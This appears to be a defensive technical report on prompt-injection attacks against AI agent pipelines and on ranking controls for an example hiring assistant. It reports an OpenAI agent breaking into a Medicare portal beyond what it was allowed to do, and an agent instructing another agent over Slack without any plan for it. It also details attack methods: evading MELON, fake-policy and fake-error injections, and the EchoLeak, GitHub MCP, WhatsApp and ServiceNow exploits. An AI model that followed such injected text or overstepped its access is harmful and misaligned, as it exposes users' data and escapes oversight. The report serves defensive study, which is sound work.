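On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate against the first two defenses had been as low as 1%, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign had been 2%. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

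Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One said company policy required the agent to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. A classifier that flagged sentences like that would also flag a lot of ordinary office mail.

An attack on a defence called MELON shows why the tester should tell the attacker how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from injected text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how MELON worked. Once the attacker knew, it added a line telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the injected instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%.

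These attackers had advantages that a false applicant would lack, including a lot of computing power and, for the classifiers, a confidence score after every attempt. But anyone can download several of these classifiers and practise on their own copies. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks, so they also warn against comparing them with one another. The more important limit for a pipeline designer is that all twelve defences change the model, its prompt or a detector beside it, and none restricts the agent's actions the way Progent or CaMeL does.

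### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Models have improved since then. The best evidence on how well they resist human attackers comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

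Participants could read the conversation they were attacking and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so an outsider would usually do worse on a single try. But for every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks from the competition on other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A company that develops its test attacks on a cheap model will probably conclude that its expensive orchestrator is safer than it is.

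By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from this competition succeeded against the newest Gemini models and some Claude models. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, showed that prompt injection was still a problem. The team set 16 AI agents to work on each attack, in eight pairs. The agents shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Together they had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every try, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

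| Target | After 150 tries | After all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. When three older Gemini Flash models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in every scenario for 150 tries. A pipeline that withstood last year's attacker can therefore fail against a stronger one even if the pipeline hasn't changed, so the company should repeat its tests when stronger models come out.

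These rates probably overstate the danger to a real product. The attack goals were unrelated to the user's task but harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor, and a model might refuse to send out private data. Kurakin and colleagues had also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. With those defences on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries, though the attacker in that test was a weaker model, GLM-5.3.

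### How many kinds of attack a test covers

An attacker that succeeds often may be using the same trick each time. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% of the Qwen cases, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim to authority. If a company trained its agents to ignore such claims, tests with the same attacker might show a large improvement even though other weaknesses remained.

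Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to look for a variety of injections. It uses a catalogue of 34 techniques, divided into 132 narrower ones. For each narrow technique, a language model writes an injection to suit the scenario. If an attempt fails, the same model diagnoses why and writes another version in the same style. One successful injection was a fake error message saying that the summary had been blocked and that the fallback was to send Alice a link.

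| Attacker, against Qwen3.6-35B | Cases broken at equal computing cost | Techniques that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed note | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, full sweep of the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| AutoPI, reworking the fixed note only | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |

The last column favors AutoPI because AutoPI searches the same catalogue that the researchers used to count techniques. AutoPI still led the other adaptive attackers, by a smaller margin, when the researchers compared equal numbers of successes. A tester with enough budget should run both kinds of attacker, one to measure how often the pipeline breaks and the other to find out in how many ways.

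### Secrets and output filters

Short tests also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions and let an adaptive attacker try to extract them. They tested nine configurations, with ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, most of the defences had leaked only small pieces of the secrets. Over longer runs, each defence that relied on the model to obey its instructions eventually leaked most or all of them, as did a filter on incoming messages.

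| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules telling the model to keep secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |

The attacker would score close to zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then suddenly score close to the maximum, so low early scores did not mean that later scores would stay low.

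Only output filtering prevented every leak in these tests. Ordinary application code compared each reply with the text of the standing instructions and blocked any reply that contained part of it. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether the filter was used alone or with all the other defences. When they removed the filter and kept the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments of the instructions, but nothing more.

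The study tested whether secrets leaked from a single chatbot, not a whole pipeline. The attacker typed directly to the model, which had no tools, so the results do not show whether a filter could stop an agent from sending an email or changing a record. The result of zero leaks is also weaker than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. A reply that spelled out a password letter by letter would have passed the filter and counted as safe. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

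The hiring assistant could use such a filter to catch strings it knows in advance, like candidates' phone numbers, in the message to Julie. But an exact-string filter would miss a paraphrase of what a candidate wrote about a health problem.

### Adaptive tests of defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues' results may not apply to defences that restrict an agent's actions, because fooling the model does not change what the rules permit. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly tested these defences against fixed attacks, the same kind of test on which the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had scored well.

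They therefore reran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in place of GPT-4o. Qwen acted as the agent and also wrote Progent's tool policies. The test used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine, already-authorised step, hoping the policy writer would permit it. The table gives attack success averaged over three runs.

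| Area | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack was weak because it used a single handwritten template and did not adjust after failures. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the template's gentle wording also made the agent less likely to follow it, which would explain why it did worse than the fixed attack. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison because this small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence.

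Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, whereas it had stayed about the same in the developers' tests. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model probably writes poor policies, so a company that uses one to save money may lose more from unfinished work.

Two other teams have tested Progent with attacks that adapted to something, though not always to Progent.

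| Test | Agent's model | Attack | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | One handwritten template aimed at the policy writer | 2.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Six rounds of revision against the defended agent | 7.7% |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Qwen3.6-35B | Attacks that had beaten the undefended agent, replayed unchanged | 7.7% |

The two 7.7% figures measure different things and match by coincidence. Damianakis and Psounis counted only attacks that had already worked without a defence, and did not revise those attacks, so an attacker who adapted to Progent should succeed more often than they measured. Ma and colleagues let the attacker adapt, but told it only whether each attempt had worked, not which defence it faced.

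That attacker was far more effective against defences that look for suspicious text. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against DataFilter, which uses a model to clean tool outputs, from 12.6% to 33.4%. It did not raise the rate against Progent. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's plan but also uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions, the rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded more often against defences that relied on a model while the agent was running.

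CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences the researchers tested, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Some of the researchers had worked on DRIFT and on ROPE, another of the defences, but not on Progent or CaMeL, so the results for the latter two are independent.

On this evidence, structural defences have not faced attacks as strong as the ones that broke the twelve defences. Six rounds of revision is a small effort next to the reinforcement learning and 500 human attackers that Nasr and colleagues used. Kurakin and colleagues studied models with their outer defences switched off, and He and colleagues left systems such as CaMeL out of their adaptive tests.

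Damianakis and Psounis note that rewording an injection cannot test CaMeL, because its planning model never reads the injection. Using more computing power to reword injections would therefore not settle the matter. A serious attacker would look for flaws in CaMeL's structure instead. Narisetty and colleagues suggest forging the labels that record where data came from, persuading the user to approve a harmful action, and probing for side channels. For the hiring assistant, a tester should add attacks that stay within the permitted actions, such as steering the choice between an invitation and a rejection. Narisetty and colleagues name such attacks as the next experiment.

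### What a result of zero means

Tests of good defences often end with no successful attacks at all. Peters-Gill and colleagues had this result for GPT-5.5 on MultiAgentDojo, where none of 949 attacks succeeded even without a defence. If each attack had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes would be

(1 − p)^949.

This falls to 2.5%, the cut-off for a standard 95% confidence interval, when p is about 0.39%. The test is therefore compatible with a true success rate near 0.4%.

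An attacker who can make k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Tries | If p = 0.4% | If p = 0.04% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 33.0% | 3.9% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 18.1% |

Five hundred tries is not many for a company that receives thousands of CVs. A tester would need to run about 36,000 attacks without a success to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is below 5%.

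Real attempts are not independent, so the actual success rate can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. The formula would predict 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because almost no attacks worked on some tasks, while others were broken quickly. But an attacker who learns can also do better than the formula predicts, as the sudden breaks in Deep and colleagues' long runs show. The 0.4% limit covers only fixed attacks like MultiAgentDojo's, so an adaptive attacker's success rate could be well above it.

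Attacks on GPT-5.5 with multi-CaMeL also failed in all 949 cases. The arithmetic is identical, but the result means something different. Without a defence, the outcome depends on how the model responds to the planted text each time, so a new wording gives the attacker another chance. Multi-CaMeL's message rule doesn't depend on the wording, so rewording the text doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

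The same is true of the hiring assistant's send_invitation tool, which accepts only a candidate's number. If the tool works as designed and the agent has no other route to the mail server, no text in a CV can make the agent email an address that is not on file. But the tool may have a flaw. Suppose an applicant can type two addresses into the email field of the application form, and the tool sends the invitation to both. That attack would work every time until someone fixed the tool. If the company puts the chance of any such flaw at 2%, the chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds is at most 2%, not 86.5%.

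So 949 blocked attempts at the same check are closer to one observation than to 949. A tester learns more by leaving the model out and sending forged calls straight to the enforcement point, as a fully hijacked agent could. The calls should include wrong recipients, expired permissions, missing labels and two addresses in one field. These tests are cheap because they need no model calls, and the company can rerun them after every software change.

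Some outcomes still depend on a model's judgement, such as whether Julie's summary exaggerates the false applicant's experience. The rules allow an exaggerated summary, so the repeated-attempts calculation applies in full, and the company needs to run adaptive attacks to estimate p.

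## What incidents and deployments show, and which controls to add first

A company's own tests cover only the attacks its testers think of. Incidents and demonstrations on real products reveal others and help the company decide which controls to add first.

### Attacks already in use

Attackers now plant instructions for agents on real websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A payment tool that accepts only payees the user has already approved would block these payments.

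*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. Ready-made tools let people attack agents without working out the wording themselves.

Suppliers, as well as criminals, can plant instructions for agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop. A list of approved network destinations would not have protected a customer who had approved Alibaba Cloud, because the agent would have sent its answer to an approved address. The customer would have needed to keep local files out of the agent's reach and treat the supplier's replies as untrusted text.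 The hiring assistant also reads replies from suppliers, in the delivery reports from Slack and mail servers.

These reports establish that people are trying. Reliable figures on how often agents obey such text outside a laboratory are scarce.

### Demonstrations on real products

Researchers have documented their own attacks much more fully. The best-known is EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and documents, and it worked in four steps:

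1. The attacker emailed an employee. The instructions in the email were worded as if for a human reader and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. The retrieval system picked out the email as relevant and put it in the model's input beside internal documents.
3. The email's text told Copilot to take sensitive information from its input and add it to the web address of an image.
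4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information out. The browser accepted only approved domains, so the researchers used a Microsoft service on the approved list that fetched outside addresses on request.

The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and reported that no customers had been affected. An information-flow rule would have stopped EchoLeak by preventing the reply from automatically triggering a web request once the input contained an outsider's text. The list of approved domains failed in the same way as in Ghosh's package proxy example.

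In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on GitHub's MCP server. A stranger posted an issue containing planted instructions in a public repository. When the owner asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent followed the instructions, copied material from the owner's private repositories and published it in the public one. The agent's credential covered all the owner's repositories, although the request concerned only one. A credential limited to that repository would have kept the agent from reading the private ones.

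A month earlier, Invariant Labs had used a different channel, the tool description, to attack an agent connected to WhatsApp. The user had also connected a second, harmless-looking tool server that belonged to the attacker. After the user approved it, the server added instructions to its tool's description, and the agent used WhatsApp's own sending tool to send the user's message history to the attacker's number. The user's software could have prevented this by locking the description to the version the user had approved. OpenAI's enterprise guide similarly advises blocking any newly exposed action until the tool's owner inside the company has reviewed it.

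Tool descriptions were the only channel on the hiring assistant's map that no outsider could write to. The WhatsApp case shows that this depends on the suppliers. If a supplier can change a description without review, the company should mark that channel as writable by outsiders too.

The case closest to the hiring assistant concerns ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed that ServiceNow's agents could, by default, find one another and hand over work. A user with few rights could write an instruction in a ticket. When a colleague with more rights asked an agent to process the ticket, that agent passed the work to a more powerful one, which could copy or change records with the colleague's rights. This worked even with ServiceNow's injection protection switched on. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving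 as designed, and it clarified its documentation. Placing the powerful agent in a separate group, where the ticket-reading agent could not find it, would have prevented that handoff.

Such demonstrations have continued in 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke agents in four ways within ten days in July, and traces all four attacks to one shared flaw. The targets ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent's memory. In August, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reported a flaw in Amazon's coding agent. A user only had to open a workspace that someone else had prepared and send the agent a message. Researchers publish the attacks that work, so these reports are weak evidence of how often agents fail, but they show that attacks can enter through ordinary material such as an email,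 a bug report, a support ticket or a folder of files.

### The Medicare portal and other overreach without an attacker

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had attacked or misled the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

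There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
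| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the incident. Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry about new measures to prevent a repeat.

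Most defences against injection would not have helped here, because the incident involved no hostile text. Even a list of approved sites might have failed, since a list for an agent researching medical spending could sensibly include a portal of medical spending statistics. The agent needed a tool that could submit only the portal's normal queries. Live monitoring could also have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, though it might not have prevented the break-in itself.

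*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a milder case at Anthropic. An agent that helps the company respond to technical incidents could read production logs, use Slack and draft a report. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived and used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

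Nobody had planned for the two agents to work together. Anthropic's permission to post on Slack had in effect included permission to instruct any agent that read Slack. The hiring assistant's notification agent also has a Slack tool, which is another reason to restrict its recipients to named people. Clinton concludes that designers should set limits without relying on what today's model seems unable to do. Companies should also rerun their tests when they change a model, even if the tools and permissions stay the same.

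### What operators say they have deployed

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of its own controls. In remote sessions, Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs in a temporary sandbox. According to Clinton, the sandbox never contains the tokens for outside services. A proxy adds them to each request, much as Tracekit Box does. All outgoing traffic passes through another proxy, which the sandbox cannot bypass or reconfigure, and can reach only approved destinations. Administrators choose which services each group of employees can connect. They can also remove individual actions, for example so that an agent can draft an email but not send it. A single switch disconnects outside services for everyone, including in active sessions.

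Clinton calls the list of approved outbound domains the strongest control against prompt injection, reasoning that an attacker who can reach only those domains has nowhere to send stolen data. EchoLeak and the Alibaba Cloud prompts show that this claim is too strong. The list also doesn't prevent harm inside the approved systems, such as the deletion of a record. It is still worth having because it removes most possible destinations for stolen data with little effort.

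By July 2026, Anthropic's internal coding agents wrote more than half of the code its staff submitted for review. The agents work in temporary virtual machines, separate from the company's production keys, and a person reviews each change. This is evidence that a company can do a lot of work under such limits. Clinton does not report attack success rates with and without the limits, so the deployment is not evidence of how well they prevent attacks.

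The other large operators have published designs that resemble systems described earlier:

- **Google** set out the protections for Chrome's browsing agent in December 2025. A second model can veto each proposed action, and it sees a description of the action but none of the web page's text. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may read and which it may act on during a task, and asks the user before steps such as payments.
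- **Microsoft** described its defences against indirect injection in July 2025. Its products marked and classified untrusted text, while FIDES appeared as research. The FIDES results on AgentDojo therefore measure a prototype and say nothing about Copilot.
- **OpenAI** introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026, for users at unusual risk. Among other limits, browsing uses only saved copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker's site.

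All three describe designs. Most published measurements are of models or prototypes, though Anthropic's trial of auto mode and Google's test of Gemini with its outer defences switched on are exceptions. Lockdown Mode is the easiest to judge without a measurement, because a request that is never sent cannot leak anything, but its users lose access to current pages.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published joint advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of given to an agent.

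Much of the technical advice follows NIST's definition of zero trust, in which a central policy decision point checks every request. The agencies illustrate the reasons with invented scenarios. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments, which look normal in the logs because a trusted agent carried them out.

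In another scenario, no tool is compromised. An employee asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs". The employee has no right to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them and the evidence is lost. The agencies recommend two controls, either of which would prevent this: checking the caller's rights as well as the agent's, and running agents where they cannot write to logs. They add that system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

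Some of the recommendations have weak support. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents, which adds little if the agents all run on the same model. The agencies also recommend injection filters. They concede that filters and other input controls only partly reduce the risk, but they don't mention how badly filters have done against adaptive attackers. The guidance groups its many recommendations by stage of development and does not rank them, so it does not show a company with a small budget where to begin.

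Read literally, the advice about low-risk tasks rules out the hiring assistant, because CVs are full of personal information and a wrong rejection can deprive someone of a job. Clinton argues against refusing such projects outright, because employees will connect agents to company systems anyway, without monitoring or an off switch. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but unapproved use is a real drawback of a ban.

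The two positions are easier to reconcile for a single task than for a whole product. Proposing interview times from candidates' numbers and free calendar slots is close to low-risk. Summarising CVs for a recruiter is sensitive but easy to correct. Rejecting applicants automatically is neither safe nor easy to correct, so the company should leave it out of the product.

### Anthropic's guide and its tiers

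Anthropic published its own guide in the same month. The announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), describes a framework with three tiers, matched to an organisation's maturity and risk tolerance, and an eight-phase workflow.

Accounts differ on the names of the tiers. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and quotes a line from the guide in which Advanced controls are expected to become the Enterprise standard in time, and "Enterprise to become Foundation". The newsletter Resilient Cyber also refers to an Enterprise tier and an Advanced tier. Pomerium's names are more likely to be the guide's own, since the quoted line uses them. The difference matters to buyers because a supplier that advertises "Advanced" controls could mean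 the middle tier or the top one.

The table gives part of Pomerium's summary. Pomerium sells access-control software, so it has a stake in the subject.

| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity, short-lived tokens | Certificates and mutual TLS | Keys held in hardware, proof of what software is running |
| Permissions | Fixed roles, deny by default | Rules that consider context | A fresh decision at every action |
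| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Encrypted memory that the host cannot read |
| Inputs and outputs | Checks on format and pattern | Filters for meaning and known attacks | Classifiers, human approval |

Foundation is meant for small teams, and most organisations should aim for Enterprise. Static API keys no longer qualify even for Foundation, so a company that still uses them should treat them as a known gap.

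The ranking by tier does not suit the hiring assistant well. It puts a fresh decision for every action in the top tier, while the Five Eyes agencies recommend it for everyone. The agencies' advice is more convincing, because an agent can change its behaviour after reading one document. Encrypted memory, by contrast, protects against a dishonest host but would not protect against a hidden line in a CV.

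### Impossible or merely tedious

The guide's most useful idea is to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Notes on the guide in jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* give rate limits, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message as examples of controls that only make an attack tedious. Such controls no longer deter an attacker whose AI agent can keep trying indefinitely at almost no cost per attempt.

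The newsletter article *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* endorses the test but doubts that attempts are cheap, since attackers have to pay for the models they use. The objection is fair, but the UK AI Security Institute's test showed that breaking in has become cheap.

The test, applied strictly, counts against some of the guide's own recommendations. According to Pomerium, the guide's advanced defence against hostile input is to mark untrusted text clearly and run classifiers on it. Both measures make injection harder without ruling it out, and adaptive attackers have beaten both kinds of defence in most attempts. *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* criticises short-lived tokens on similar grounds, because a thief can still use them until they expire. It recommends that the agent sign every request with a private key instead, though a hijacked agent could still sign an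 attacker's requests.

The test can also lead a designer to reject a useful control. Under a cap of 240 records per task, an attacker could still steal records and come back for more in the next task, but the cap keeps the other 11,760 applicants out of a single incident. A designer should therefore ask whether an attack can still succeed under each control and, if so, how much the attacker could take.

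*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes the rest of the guide much more strongly, noting that it has no named authors and no references. It objects that the guide's history of zero trust skips from a 1994 doctoral thesis to NIST's 2020 publication, omitting the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. It also disputes the claim that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. Civilian agencies had initial goals for 2024, and the 2027 deadline covers a set of 91 activities in the Department of Defense. The article still judges the security content competent. The historical errors don't make the guide's controls ineffective, but readers cannot trace its technical claims to any evidence, so its tiers are best treated as one company's opinion.

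### Least agency

Both Clinton and the guide rely on least agency, a principle from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. Least agency extends least privilege by also limiting how much an agent can decide for itself. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to OWASP's group on agent security, gives the example of an agent that needs to look something up in a database. The agent should get a fixed query with blanks to fill in, because the freedom to write any query would let it decide too much.

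The hiring assistant already has such a tool in send_invitation.

OpenAI's guide shows why limits on access are not enough. An agent that pays invoices detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, so the agent renews the subscription. Every permission check passes, yet the agent has committed the company to a contract nobody asked for. Like the Medicare breach, this happens without an attacker, so a defence that checks only for injected text would miss it.

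Resilient Cyber also warns against treating a soft boundary, such as a standing instruction to ask before deleting files, as a hard one that software enforces. OpenAI has a similar rule that a company should never rely only on an advisory check, such as a second model's opinion, to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

The three main sources of advice differ most on where to start and how far to automate:

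| | Five Eyes agencies | OpenAI's guide | Anthropic's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive only | Any, with stronger controls as the possible impact grows | Any, with the tier matched to the risk |
| Where to start | A list of prerequisites, unranked | An inventory of agents, their owners and what each can reach | Identity |
| Response to an incident | Software cuts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly | Software takes only narrow steps approved in advance | People decide on containment; software keeps the records |

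OpenAI's position on incidents suits the hiring assistant best. Software should suspend a task after repeated refusals, and a person should decide whether to tell the candidates.

### An order for the hiring assistant

A company cannot add all these controls at once, so the order below is based on the harm each one prevents, its cost and the strength of the evidence. The costs are rough estimates for a company that starts with four agents in one program, with shared passwords and an open internet connection.

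| Order | Control | Harm it prevents | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove tools, memory and permissions that the tasks do not need; replace free-text email with send_invitation | Candidates' details emailed to the false applicant | Low, but recruiters lose personal notes | Strong, since no wording can call a tool that does not exist |
| 2 | Restrict outbound connections and move keys into separate containers with the tools | Data sent to any internet address; stolen passwords | Low to medium | Strong for unapproved addresses; EchoLeak got out through an approved one |
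| 3 | Apply the recruiter's access rights to CVs and database rows | Exposure of other recruiters' applicants | Medium | Strong for records the recruiter cannot read, none for the rest |
| 4 | Give each agent an identity and short-lived tokens; log every call under a task number; build a way to stop a task | Little directly, but incidents end sooner | Medium | Mostly operators' descriptions, and the delay in the Medicare case |
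| 5 | Check the arguments of every call against a policy for the task | Wrong recipients, repeated calls, use after the task ends | Medium, with constant upkeep | Good in tests, though few attackers adapted to it |
| 6 | Pass applicants' text between agents only as data | Instructions relayed from a CV to another agent's plan | High in lost tasks | A proof and good tests, with few adaptive attacks |
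| 7 | Add classifiers and a second model that reviews actions | Some misuse of permitted actions | Low to install, then a steady supply of false alarms | Weak against attackers who adapt |

The first step takes little work because it mostly consists of removing access and features. It would also have limited the damage in several of the cases above. The GitHub agent did not need access to private repositories to read public issues, and the ServiceNow agent that read tickets did not need to call on a more powerful agent. The company should also switch off the assistant's long-term memory in this step, and turn it back on only when it can keep memories from different recruiters and tasks separate.

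Identity comes fourth here, whereas Anthropic's guide puts it first because access rules and logs depend on it. A rule such as "only the notification agent may call Slack" does depend on identity. But a developer can delete the general email tool, close the network and enforce the recruiter's rights before any agent has a certificate, and those steps prevent more harm per week of work than giving agents identities does. If a company already issues certificates to its cloud services, identity should come first because the company could add it almost at once.

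Passing applicants' text only as data addresses the false applicant's hidden line most directly, but it comes late because the earlier steps have already removed the worst outcomes and because several models completed far fewer tasks with it in the tests of multi-CaMeL. For ranking candidates, the company can adopt the less demanding map-reduce pattern much sooner.

Human approval has no row of its own because its value depends on how rarely the assistant asks for it. From the first day, the recruiter should confirm the candidate list before invitations go out, and should see few other approval requests.

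The company should expand the assistant's powers in the same order as it adds protections. The Five Eyes agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages, and Anthropic starts with a small group of users and watches the logs before it expands access. The hiring assistant could begin by showing summaries only to the recruiter who asked for them, which requires the first three steps. Messages to Julie could follow once the fourth and fifth steps are in place and the company has tested them with forged calls. Invitations would come next. Free-form messages to candidates should wait for the sixth step, and the company may never need them.

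Other pipelines need a different order. If an agent runs code or uses complicated software to open files from strangers, a sandbox should come first. The document agent's PDF reader is a small example, and the company should move it into a micro-VM during the second step. If an agent browses the open web, a short list of allowed destinations is impractical, so the company should instead remove the agent's access to private data, in line with Meta's Rule of Two.
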